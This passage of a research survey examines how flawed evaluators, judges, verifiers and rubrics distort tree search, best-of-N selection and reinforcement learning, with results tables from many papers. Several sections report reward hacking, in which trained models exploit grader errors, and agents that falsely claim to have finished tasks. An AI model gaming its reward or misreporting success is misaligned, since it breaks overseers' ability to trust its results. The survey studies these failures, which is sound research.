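*PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a game in which players use arithmetic to turn four numbers into 24. The example uses the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, with invented scores.

| First step | Numbers left | Score | Can they still make 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 8 | 7, 8, 12 | 82 | No |
| 8 ÷ 4 | 2, 7, 8 | 80 | No |
| 8 ÷ 8 | 1, 4, 7 | 76 | Yes, (7 − 1) × 4 |

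A search that keeps the two highest-scored branches discards the only one that can succeed. If the second branch had scored five points lower, the search would have kept the third instead.

When the evaluator scores a bad branch too high, the search wastes effort on it but eventually reaches a dead end, whereas a good branch scored too low is never explored, so the search never discovers the mistake. An evaluator given three finished calculations could check which one equals 24.

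The risk of losing a good plan grows with the plan's length. Suppose only one sequence of steps leads to a good plan, and the search keeps it 90% of the time at each step. If these chances are independent, the search still has that sequence after ten steps only about 35% of the time.

Qian and colleagues also tested an evaluator on 50-stop routing problems with known best routes. They averaged 16 scores for each possible next stop. At points where the scores conflicted with the best route, the best next stop was outside the top four candidates 64.4% of the time and outside the top six 39.1% of the time. These rates would probably be lower over all decisions, and missing the best next stop may make the route only slightly longer. But averaging would have removed most random error, so the evaluator must have made the same mistakes repeatedly.

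### How accurate the evaluator has to be

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) tested whether tree search was worth the computation it takes with the models of the time. CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries and short programs for school mathematics problems. In re-ranking (best-of-N with five candidates), an evaluator scored finished programs. In tree search, the evaluator guided the writing of each program one piece at a time.

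The first experiment simulated an evaluator with adjustable accuracy. The evaluator calculated the true score *s* from the right answer, then returned *s* with probability *τ* and 1 − *s* otherwise. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when *τ* was 0.8 or lower and began to do better at about 0.9. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as re-ranking.

Tree search probably needs a better evaluator because it gives scoring errors more chances to affect the result. This version completed each partial program in several ways and gave the new step the highest score any completion received, so the optimizer's curse also applies within the search. If the evaluator independently gives each wrong program full marks 10% of the time, at least one of ten wrong programs will get full marks about 65% of the time.

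Chen and colleagues then used real evaluators. The table shows their results on Spider, a set of database questions. Without selection, CodeLlama-13B answered 62.3% correctly.

| Evaluator | Pairs in the right order | Re-ranking | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 58.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-3.5, shown the results of running each query | 90.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B, also shown the results | 88.5% | 70.3% | 67.5% |
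| Simulated evaluator without errors | 100% | 71.0% | 76.2% |

Running the queries made the evaluators much more accurate, but tree search still didn't beat re-ranking, even at 90% accuracy. The 90% threshold is probably optimistic because the simulated evaluator made random mistakes, while a real one tends to overrate the same kinds of program. With the fine-tuned evaluator, tree search failed on 28 questions that re-ranking got right. In 17 of these, the evaluator scored a wrong program above a right one. In the other 11, the search stopped before finding a right program.

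Today's evaluators are much stronger. GPT-4-Turbo already ordered 93.8% of pairs correctly on the mathematics problems, but Chen and colleagues left it out of the searches because of its cost. Their results are good evidence that tree search needs accurate scores, but not that tree search fails with current models.

### Larger searches can miss more solutions

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared search with generating many independent solutions. At each step, their search generated eight candidates for every partial solution it kept. Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B generated the solutions, and networks trained to score partial solutions evaluated them.

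The evaluator estimated each partial solution's chance of leading to the right answer. The table shows how many percentage points higher coverage was with search than with independent sampling, for DeepSeekMath on competition problems. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was right.

| Difficulty | One finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
|---|---|---|
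| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |

Search helped when it was limited to one finished solution, but it fell behind when allowed 32, especially on hard problems. Search had an advantage in this comparison because it generated about eight times as many steps per finished solution.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution up to 16 times to see whether it could still lead to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the search at some step had at least one partial solution that could still succeed but discarded all such solutions. This happened most often when few of the candidates could succeed. Ji and colleagues similarly found that a judge ranked answers worse when right ones were rare.

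Using coverage as the measure means assuming that somebody can recognize a correct solution at the end. If an imperfect evaluator also chose the final solution, independent sampling would lose part of its advantage. The result therefore matters most for tasks such as formal proofs, where a program can check every finished attempt.

### Discarding branches more safely

Adding some randomness can reduce the damage. When Yu and colleagues chose partial solutions at random but favored those with high scores, the search kept a workable one 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points more often.

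Another option is to discard a branch only if its score is far below the best. Qian and colleagues calculate how large the gap in true quality must be for this to be safe. If the evaluator's average score for any candidate can differ from its true quality by up to *L*, their rule can, with enough repeated scores, safely discard a candidate that is worse than the best by more than 4*L*. Biases in opposite directions can hide a difference of 2*L*, and the rule must allow for another 2*L* because the directions are unknown. If scores out of 100 can be biased by up to five points, the rule can guarantee a safe decision only for gaps above 20 points, however many times the evaluator scores each candidate.

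In practice *L* is unknown, so they set the allowed gap from labeled tasks by measuring how far below the leader the workable branches scored. On average across three kinds of task and five search methods, this clearly improved results when the search was limited to 100 or 200 model requests per task. With a limit of 500, it reduced the number of requests used by 9% without clearly changing the results. However, the guarantee covers only the branches that the original search encounters, and the new rule can lead the search to others.

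*Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026) describes a search that removes a group of branches after exploring it heavily, which pushes the search towards different plans. With weaker evaluators, this search still had the best average accuracy of the methods compared, ranking first on three of four tasks and second on the other. So how accurate an evaluator needs to be depends on the design of the search as well as on the task.

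### Feasible travel plans

A finished plan may be impossible to carry out, or feasible but poor. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tests for these two failures separately in travel itineraries. Fixed rules first check matters such as opening hours and the order of events. A plan with the wrong format scores −3, one that breaks a common-sense rule scores 0, and a feasible one scores at least 2. Only feasible plans earn further points for quality and fit with the traveler's wishes, so an appealing but impossible itinerary can't outscore a feasible one.

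The first stage matters because about a quarter of GPT-5.4's plans for simple requests failed it. To test the second stage, 203 travel experts compared 1,468 pairs of feasible plans, with three experts per pair. The table shows how often judges chose the plan that most of the experts preferred. Choosing at random would match the experts' majority 50% of the time.

| Judge | Separate scores | Separate scores, without ties | Direct comparison |
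|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 57% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 62% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 61% | 60% |

Ties explain much of the poor result with separate scores, as in Landesberg's replays. Even without ties, the judges were only modestly better than chance. Two experts agreed 72% of the time, so part of the disagreement is a matter of taste.

Qu and colleagues also built a combined score, mostly from rule-based measures such as how tightly each day is packed, and chose the weights to match the experts' preferences. With Gemini 3.1 Pro rating a few subjective qualities, the score agreed with the experts 61% of the time, hardly more often than Gemini did when it compared plans directly. Agreement would probably have been much higher if the test had included infeasible plans, just as including deliberately bad answers improved the results of Landesberg's judge.

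### Leniency towards research plans

A program can't check whether a research plan is feasible by applying rules, as it can with an itinerary. In *Idea2Plan*, Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) asked models to turn the central ideas of recent machine-learning papers into research plans. Judges graded each plan against yes-or-no criteria drawn from the paper, such as whether the plan defined a suitable measure of success.

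Two people graded 30 of these plans by the same criteria and agreed on 88.4% of the verdicts. A third person settled the rest. The last column of the table is approximate because it is calculated from published averages.

| Judge | Met criteria that it credited | Unmet criteria that it credited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97% | 28% |
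| GPT-5 | 96% | 7% |

Every judge wrongly credited more criteria than it wrongly denied. As with Zhu's checklists of facts, this leniency raises weak work's scores most. At GPT-5-mini's error rates, a plan that meets 80% of the criteria would score about 83%, and one that meets 20% would score about 42%, shrinking the gap from 60 points to 41.

GPT-5 made errors much less often, so a strong judge can apply such a list fairly well. The list itself may not identify the best plan, however. Huang and colleagues tried to include only what any sound plan would need, but the criteria came from one published design, so a good plan that takes another approach could lose marks even if the judge makes no mistakes. Testing whether high-scoring plans lead to better research would require carrying them out.

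### One flawed step in a long record

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested whether judges notice a single flaw in the work of research agents, which search for sources and write reports. They had a language model insert one specific fault into each real record, such as an invented finding or a search that ignored part of the question, and leave everything else the same. Two people checked that the fault was present in the edited version and absent from the original. Of the 472 resulting pairs, 140 had a fault in the reasoning, 132 in the use of tools and 200 in the final report.

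Each judge scored the two versions separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score. GPT-OSS-120B did best on the reasoning pairs, succeeding on 45.7%, and GPT-5.3-Codex did best on the tool-use pairs (54.5%) and the reports (47.5%). Because a tie counts as a failure, a success rate below 50% doesn't mean that a judge did worse than chance. Qwen3-32B succeeded on 0% of the reasoning pairs, most likely because it gave both versions the same score in nearly every pair.

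Judges did better when they scored only a step or passage instead of the whole record or report:

| Judge | Whole record | One step | Whole report | One passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |

One bad step is a small part of a long record and may not change an overall score on a five-point scale. But the step-by-step test also made the task easier by showing the judge the edited step directly. In practice, the judge would have to check every step and could raise a false alarm on each one. Some faults were also easier to see in the whole record, such as an agent's failure to identify what was missing when it summarized its findings.

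Judges did worse still when they had to pick the original from a set that included four to seven flawed versions. Some drop is unavoidable, since the judge must prefer the original to every flawed version. If a judge preferred the original in half of all pairs and the outcomes were independent, it would pick the original over all five flawed versions in a set only about 3% of the time. Accuracy fell most when the faults were in the process, probably because each version was long and had its fault in a different place.

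REFLECT is a demanding test because the two versions are almost identical. A real mistake often affects later steps, which gives the judge more evidence, but REFLECT left the later steps unchanged. The low success rates therefore show that judges miss isolated faults, but they don't show that judges fail to tell good research from bad about half the time.

### Successful and failed agent runs

Judges do much better when they only have to decide whether an agent completed its task. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs by agents operating Android phones, of which people labeled 492 as successes and 439 as failures. Thirty combinations of model and judging method classified 76% to 91% of the runs correctly.

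We can also calculate the two acceptance rates from their published figures. The table compares judges that saw only the final screenshot with judges that saw up to 48 screenshots and a description of each action.

| Judge | What it saw | Successes accepted | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Final screenshot | 82% | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | Up to 48 screenshots | 95% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Final screenshot | 88% | 17% |
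| Gemini 3 Flash | Up to 48 screenshots | 96% | 15% |

Seeing more of the run mostly helped the judges recognize successes. An agent may complete its task and then open another screen, so the final screenshot may not show that it succeeded. The judges were little or no better at catching failures. Even the most accurate judge, Gemini 3 Flash with the full set of screenshots, accepted about one in seven failed runs.

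Whether judges mostly rejected successes or accepted failures depended on the model and the method. Wang, Gu and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five existing judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of 48 such errors were rejected successes. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were accepted failures, in which the agent had often done only part of the task or ignored a condition such as finding the *nearest* parking lot. Yet with the simpler method in the table, GPT-5-mini accepted failures more often than it rejected successes.

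These judges weren't generally more lenient towards agents from their own model family, unlike the models that judged medical images. After adjustment for other differences, the Qwen judge's false acceptance rate was 8.8 points lower on runs by an agent from its own family, and GPT-5-mini showed no clear difference. This may be because judging a phone screen depends less on solving the task again, so mistakes shared by the judge and the agent matter less.

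Judges have more trouble when an agent wrongly claims to have finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, and 1,879 on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps through code. These false claims made up 45% to 48% of the failures in some customer-service settings but 3% in another.

No judge separated false successes from other runs with an AUC above 0.65 on tau2-bench or 0.54 on AppWorld (0.5 is chance). The judges relied on confident closing words on tau2-bench and on the amount of activity on AppWorld. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld, but they need labeled runs from the same setting and may not work elsewhere. The phone judges may have done much better because they could often see on the screen whether something had changed.

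### What a program can check

A program can replace the judge when the rules of a task are fully specified. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) uses a program called VAL to check plans written in a formal planning language. VAL tests whether every action is possible when the plan reaches it and whether the last action achieves the goal. It also identifies the first impossible action, if there is one. An exact search then finds the length of the shortest plan, which shows whether a valid plan is also optimal.

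A simulator can also check a whole plan, so no evaluator has to score unfinished ones. In *Query-Efficient Planning with Language Models* (2024), Gonzalez-Pumariega, Chen and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model with a limited number of simulator calls. In the first, the model rated partial plans during a tree search. In the second, it wrote complete plans and revised them after the simulator reported an error. The first method solved 4% of delivery problems and the second solved 82%. On simulated cooking tasks, they solved 17% and 57%. Bad ratings aren't the only possible cause of the gap, because the search also used many simulator calls to explore branches and couldn't learn from error messages.

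For phone agents, a program can check the state of the device. Wang, Gu and colleagues compared such a program with three judges on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks. Their figures imply these rates for 205 runs:

| Evaluator | Successes accepted | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 87% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 94% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 94% | 14% |

The program accepted almost no failures but rejected more successes than two of the judges did. GPT-5.2 and Qwen had the same overall accuracy, 88.8%, but made opposite kinds of errors. The program is the safest choice when a false acceptance would be harmful, but someone has to write checking code for every task.

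Programs can check parts of plans and reports, as the travel rules do, but a judge or a person has to decide which of two feasible itineraries is more enjoyable, whether a source supports a claim, or whether an untested research plan is promising.

Even a correct check of the result can miss how an agent achieved it. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites earlier work in which many runs passed their tests through fragile trial and error. A judge could look for signs of this, such as a long run, but length can mislead. Longer runs fail more often overall, but an analysis of 9,374 runs found that the pattern reverses after adjusting for task difficulty. A judge that marks down long runs could therefore look accurate across many tasks and still choose the worse of two attempts at the same task.

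## Training models on imperfect scores

Training uses the evaluator's scores to change the generator, which best-of-N leaves unchanged. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the generator writes several answers to each prompt, the evaluator scores them, and an update makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. After hundreds of updates, the evaluator is scoring a different mix of candidates from the one the developer tested it on.

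Suppose a developer repeatedly retrains a generator on those of its answers that a verifier accepts. At the start, 30% of the answers are right, and 1% are a rare type of wrong answer that the verifier always accepts. The verifier also accepts 95% of the right answers and 69% of the other wrong ones.

| Rounds of training | Right answers | Rare type of error | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 69% |
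| 1 | 37% | 1% | 62% |
| 5 | 66% | 3% | 31% |
| 16 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| 66 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 100 | 15% | 85% | 0% |

Best-of-N with this verifier levels off at 37%, the accuracy after one round of training. Further training raises accuracy far above that, because each round filters the answers of a generator that has already improved. But the verifier rejects 5% of right answers, which gives the rare type of error a small, permanent advantage, and these errors eventually displace the right answers. A test of the verifier before training would hardly have revealed the problem, because the rare type raises the false acceptance rate only from 69.0% to 69.4%.

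### Reward over-optimization

Reward over-optimization occurs when a model's score keeps rising during training while its true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then used the smaller models' scores for best-of-N selection or to train a generator. With both methods, quality as measured by the 6-billion-parameter model rose at first and then fell.

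To compare different amounts of optimization, they used the KL divergence from the original generator. It is zero when every answer is as likely as before, and it grows as the probabilities shift. If *d* is its square root, the gain in quality approximately follows

best-of-N: *d*(*a* − *bd*), and reinforcement learning: *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*),

where *a* describes the early gain and *b* how quickly errors erode it. The best-of-N gain peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), so halving *b* doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and then tested it with up to 60,000.

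Larger reward models and more training data both helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from training, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from the original generator. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original. In these experiments the penalty worked like stopping training early, because it didn't improve quality at any given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

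Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the shift in candidates. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the reward model's training data, the model may learn to reward length, and the generator may then write far longer answers than people want. Independent Gaussian errors can't explain the fall, because they make a high score less informative but never misleading. The experiment leaves out any error from differences between the stand-in and real people.

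More data from the stand-in helps, but with strongly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain rose linearly with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons, and √(ln *M*) grows by only 40% over that 500-fold range. They tested this rule with best-of-N and with a reweighting of stored answers that imitates training, but haven't yet tested it by training a generator.

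### Errors among the highest scores

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines which scoring errors do the most damage. It considers training that maximizes the average score minus *β* times the KL divergence from the original model. Ideally, this training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/*β*), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A smaller *β* means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization.

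Let an answer's quality be its rank among the original generator's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and let scores also be spread evenly from 0 to 1. If *g*(*u*) is the true quality of an answer that scores *u*, the trained generator's expected quality is

∫₀¹ *g*(*u*) e^(*u*/*β*) d*u* / [*β*(e^(1/*β*) − 1)].

This is the quantile identity for best-of-N with different weights. The denominator only makes the weights add up to 1. Because the weight grows exponentially with the score, errors among high-scoring answers matter far more than errors among low-scoring ones. With *β* = 0.1, an answer that scores 1 has about 22,000 times the weight of one that scores 0, and the top tenth of scores has 63% of the total weight, compared with 65% in best-of-10.

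Zhang and colleagues compare an evaluator that reverses the order of the best answers with one that reverses the order of the worst answers. The table applies their formula to evaluators that reverse half of the ranking. Expected quality here is also the chance of beating a random answer from the original generator.

| *β* | Correct ranking | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
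| 1 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 95% | 55% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

Reversing the ranking of the worst half of answers hardly matters, because training makes those answers very unlikely anyway. Reversing the ranking of the best half produces the familiar rise and fall in expected quality. An evaluator can get most of the ranking wrong and still be useful. If it ranks only the best tenth correctly and reverses the rest, expected quality is 64% at *β* = 0.1 but 97% at *β* = 0.02.

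However, confusing excellent answers with very good ones can't ruin a model by itself. If the evaluator reverses the order of only the best tenth of answers, expected quality is still 92% at *β* = 0.02 and never drops below 90% under stronger optimization. Quality collapses only if poor answers get top scores, as happened with the rare type of error in the opening example. The formula covers that case too, because its weights depend on the score, not the quality. But it assumes that equally good answers always get the same score, which may not hold for real evaluators.

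### Refining rubrics with better answers

An evaluator that has to separate excellent answers from very good ones needs examples of both, but the generator rarely produces such answers before training. Zhang and colleagues took examples from stronger models and used them to improve rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. An answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

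GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then compared two answers and added or changed criteria to tell them apart. For example, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the answer to call for urgent imaging. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the "diverse" version, the researchers collected 16 answers per prompt from several leading models and repeatedly refined the rubric using the two answers that scored highest under it.

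GPT-4.1-mini then applied the rubrics while Qwen3-8B-Base trained on the scores. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The last two columns show how often the rubric scores matched GPT-4.1's judgments of pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B (strong) and Qwen3-8B-Base (weak).

| Rubric | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Agreement on strong pairs | Agreement on weak pairs |
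|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt only | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined on 1 good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined on 1 great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined on 4 great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined on 4 great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The untrained model won 10.8% of comparisons in health and 5.8% in finance. Ties counted as errors, so a rubric with agreement below 50% was not necessarily worse than chance.

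Comparing one good pair with one great pair tests the theory most clearly, since both rubrics had the same number of refinements. The great pair raised agreement on strong answers and lowered it slightly on weak ones, and it raised the win rate by 4.1 points in health and 3.1 in finance. The health gain is only about two standard errors with 1,000 test prompts. The other rows are harder to interpret. Four great pairs improved agreement on both kinds of answer, and the diverse version had the highest win rates despite slightly lower agreement on strong pairs.

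GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the results, and a smaller model from the same family graded the answers during training. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for both roles so that a mismatch between the rubric writer's and the judge's preferences wouldn't affect the comparison. The win rates therefore measure how well each rubric conveyed GPT-4.1's preferences, not whether a doctor or financial analyst would agree with its judgments. Tests based on experts' criteria give some independent support. The score rose from 0.30 with the initial rubrics to 0.35 with the diverse ones on HealthBench, and from 0.27 to 0.30 on the finance test.

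In longer training runs, models trained with the initial rubrics or those refined on a single pair peaked early and then declined rapidly. The diverse rubrics delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. *CARE* (2026) extends the theory to rubrics that change during training. It argues that a developer must keep checking accuracy on the highest-scoring answers, because these change as the generator improves.

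### Weak graders and incomplete rubrics

A rubric-based score can be wrong because the grader misapplies a criterion or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same answers against the same rubrics.

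Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited a criterion in 10.3% of its medical verdicts and wrongly denied one in 6.8%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 4.8% and 3.2%. (These are shares of all verdicts, so they aren't comparable with the acceptance rates in earlier sections.)

Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the grader had newly credited since the previous check. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of these credits that all three checking models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The share could have risen even if the weak grader's error rate stayed the same. As fewer criteria remain that the generator can easily learn to meet, fewer of the new credits are genuine, so mistakes make up a larger share of them.

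The model trained with the weak grader also got worse on HealthBench after step 200, losing a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader was still improving. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar run on medical questions. The training score climbed to 72%, but the score on a harder outside test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell.

A stronger grader didn't solve the problem of incomplete rubrics. The checking models preferred the trained model when they used the rubrics, but strong judges without rubrics preferred the original model. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

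Rubric scores also give the model being trained little information about which answers are better when nearly every answer gets full marks. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a model learned to generate images of people wearing chosen clothes. When its training score peaked, the judge marked only 3% of the criteria as failed. The score then collapsed, and by the end of the run the judge was failing 19% of the criteria. The paper attributes the collapse to the judge giving different verdicts on images of similar quality at different points in training.

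### Harmless and helpful errors

Not every scoring error makes training worse. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze how probability moves between answers during training. In the simplest version of their model, an answer gains ground at the rate

probability of the answer × (its score − the current average score).

Training makes an answer less likely if it scores below the average, so its exact score rarely matters. A scoring error on a very unlikely answer also has little effect at first, because the generator hardly ever writes that answer.

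An error can even help if it lowers the score of a mediocre answer. Suppose the best answer has a true score of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a score of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the rest score −1. The average score is −0.64. Both answers score above that, so training makes both more likely, but the mediocre one's probability rises about 176 times as fast because it is more common. Once the generator writes the mediocre answer nearly every time, the average is close to 0.8, and the best answer is so rare that its probability rises slowly. If the evaluator wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, training moves directly towards the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can shorten training by an arbitrarily large amount if the best answer is rare enough initially. For the same reason, giving a common bad answer a middling score can slow training, even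 if the best answer scores higher.

The same problem can arise when a developer gives partial credit. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions in each answer. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each could teach the model only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. But if the model almost never produces a fully correct answer, all-or-nothing scoring rarely rewards it, and the model may need partial credit to start learning.

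They also used the analysis to develop a new measure of a reward model's accuracy, which ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse answers score below the generator's current average. To test it, they trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, and used another reward model as the measure of true quality. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary ranking accuracy, but its correlation with improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. A developer still can't reliably choose a reward model for training from its accuracy on a fixed set of answers, even with a measure designed for the purpose.

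These results agree with *Chasing the Tail* that errors on low-scoring answers do little harm. The two analyses seem to disagree about rare answers, which Shang and colleagues treat as negligible, while Zhang and colleagues treat the high-scoring ones as decisive. The difference comes mostly from the amount of training. Zhang and colleagues describe the ideal end point, where a top-scoring answer may have become thousands of times more likely. Shang and colleagues describe the training process, and their guarantee that errors on rare answers are harmless weakens exponentially as training continues. A rare error with a high score can therefore be harmless in a short training run but dominate a long one.

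### Random and learnable errors on checkable tasks

For mathematics and code, developers usually train on accept-or-reject verdicts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how accuracy changes when a verifier's errors are random. If *p* is the generator's accuracy on a prompt, *t* the true acceptance rate and *f* the false acceptance rate, then *p* changes at a rate proportional to

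(*t* − *f*) × *p*²(1 − *p*)² / *σ*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the verdicts. Accuracy rises towards 100% if *t* exceeds *f*, stays the same if they are equal, and falls towards zero if *f* is larger. As long as *t* is larger, random errors slow learning down without changing where it ends. If the generator never gets the answer right, *p* is zero and learning can't start. In experiments with Python tasks, training did switch from improving accuracy to reducing it where *t* and *f* were equal.

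A verifier's value for training can therefore differ from its value for selection. In the earlier comparison of process reward models, the strict verifier was nine points better than the lenient one for best-of-16. But *t* − *f* is 0.26 for both, so the theory predicts they would be about equally good for training. In practice, false acceptances seem to do somewhat more harm than false rejections. In *Checking the Checkers*, the Python experiments with *t* − *f* at 0.3 ended with an accuracy of 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% without errors.

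The survey also shows that different kinds of verifier make different errors. On MATH-500, a program that compared final answers with a key rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. False rejections still hurt training. In one experiment, correcting a rule-based checker's false rejections raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

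Models can tolerate a lot of random error, though some tolerate less than others. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the verdicts on 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Errors that a generator can learn to exploit are more dangerous. When one small model trained on the scores of a process reward model, its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31%. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that the outcome depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the generator can find and repeat the errors.

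Several recent experiments support this conclusion. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) kept the false acceptance rate fixed and varied how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer. The more prompts shared it, the more the model learned to give it. Training a separate copy of the model for each prompt removed the effect, so the harm came from a habit that carried over between prompts. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), when half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, acceptance rose during training while correctness fell. When only a tenth were wrong, both rose throughout the experiment. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on deliberately damaged verifiers while an exact verifier scored every answer. One verifier that accepted too much reduced true performance in every repetition, and another did even more harm.

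A verifier may also get worse as training succeeds. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers accept a larger share of a strong generator's errors than of a weak one's, and successful training makes a generator stronger. If the same pattern holds during training, *f* rises towards *t* and the useful signal shrinks. Nobody has measured this directly, and the evidence on training is narrow. Of the 46 training studies in *Checking the Checkers*, 44 used a Qwen model, and most dealt with mathematics. Results from Qwen models can be misleading, because one of them gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. A higher test score after training is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator was good unless the developer compares it with the score from a run on random rewards.

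## Whether statistical correction or more judges can repair the errors

A developer who can't improve a judge can still try to compensate for its errors in two ways. Statistical correction uses a small set of trusted labels to measure how often the judge errs, then adjusts its overall results for those errors. A panel combines the verdicts of several judges. Correction can repair an average, such as a model's accuracy on a benchmark, but it doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. A panel could in principle repair individual verdicts as well.

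### The standard correction

Suppose a judge with true acceptance rate *t* and false acceptance rate *f* grades a model whose true accuracy is *p*. The share of answers it accepts is *q* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true accuracy:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

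*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. This judge gives a score of 42% to a model that is right 20% of the time, and 87% to one that is right 95% of the time. The score matches the model's accuracy only when that accuracy is 75%. The raw scores shrink every gap between models to 60% of its true size, and the correction restores the full gap.

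Estimates of *t* and *f* come from a calibration set, a sample of answers with trusted labels. The share of right answers in this set doesn't have to match the benchmark's, because it doesn't affect *t* or *f*. Landesberg and Narayan tested this by varying the share. The correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while their own method, which calibrates continuous scores, was off by up to 14 points. When the shares matched, however, their method needed far fewer labels to reach the same precision.

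The correction needs many labels because it divides by *t* − *f*. An error of one point in the observed rate becomes 1.7 points in the corrected rate when *t* − *f* is 0.6, and ten points when it is 0.1. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) has an extreme example, in which a judge checked whether recommended items were in a catalog. For the film catalog, the researchers had only three labeled examples of items that weren't in it, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

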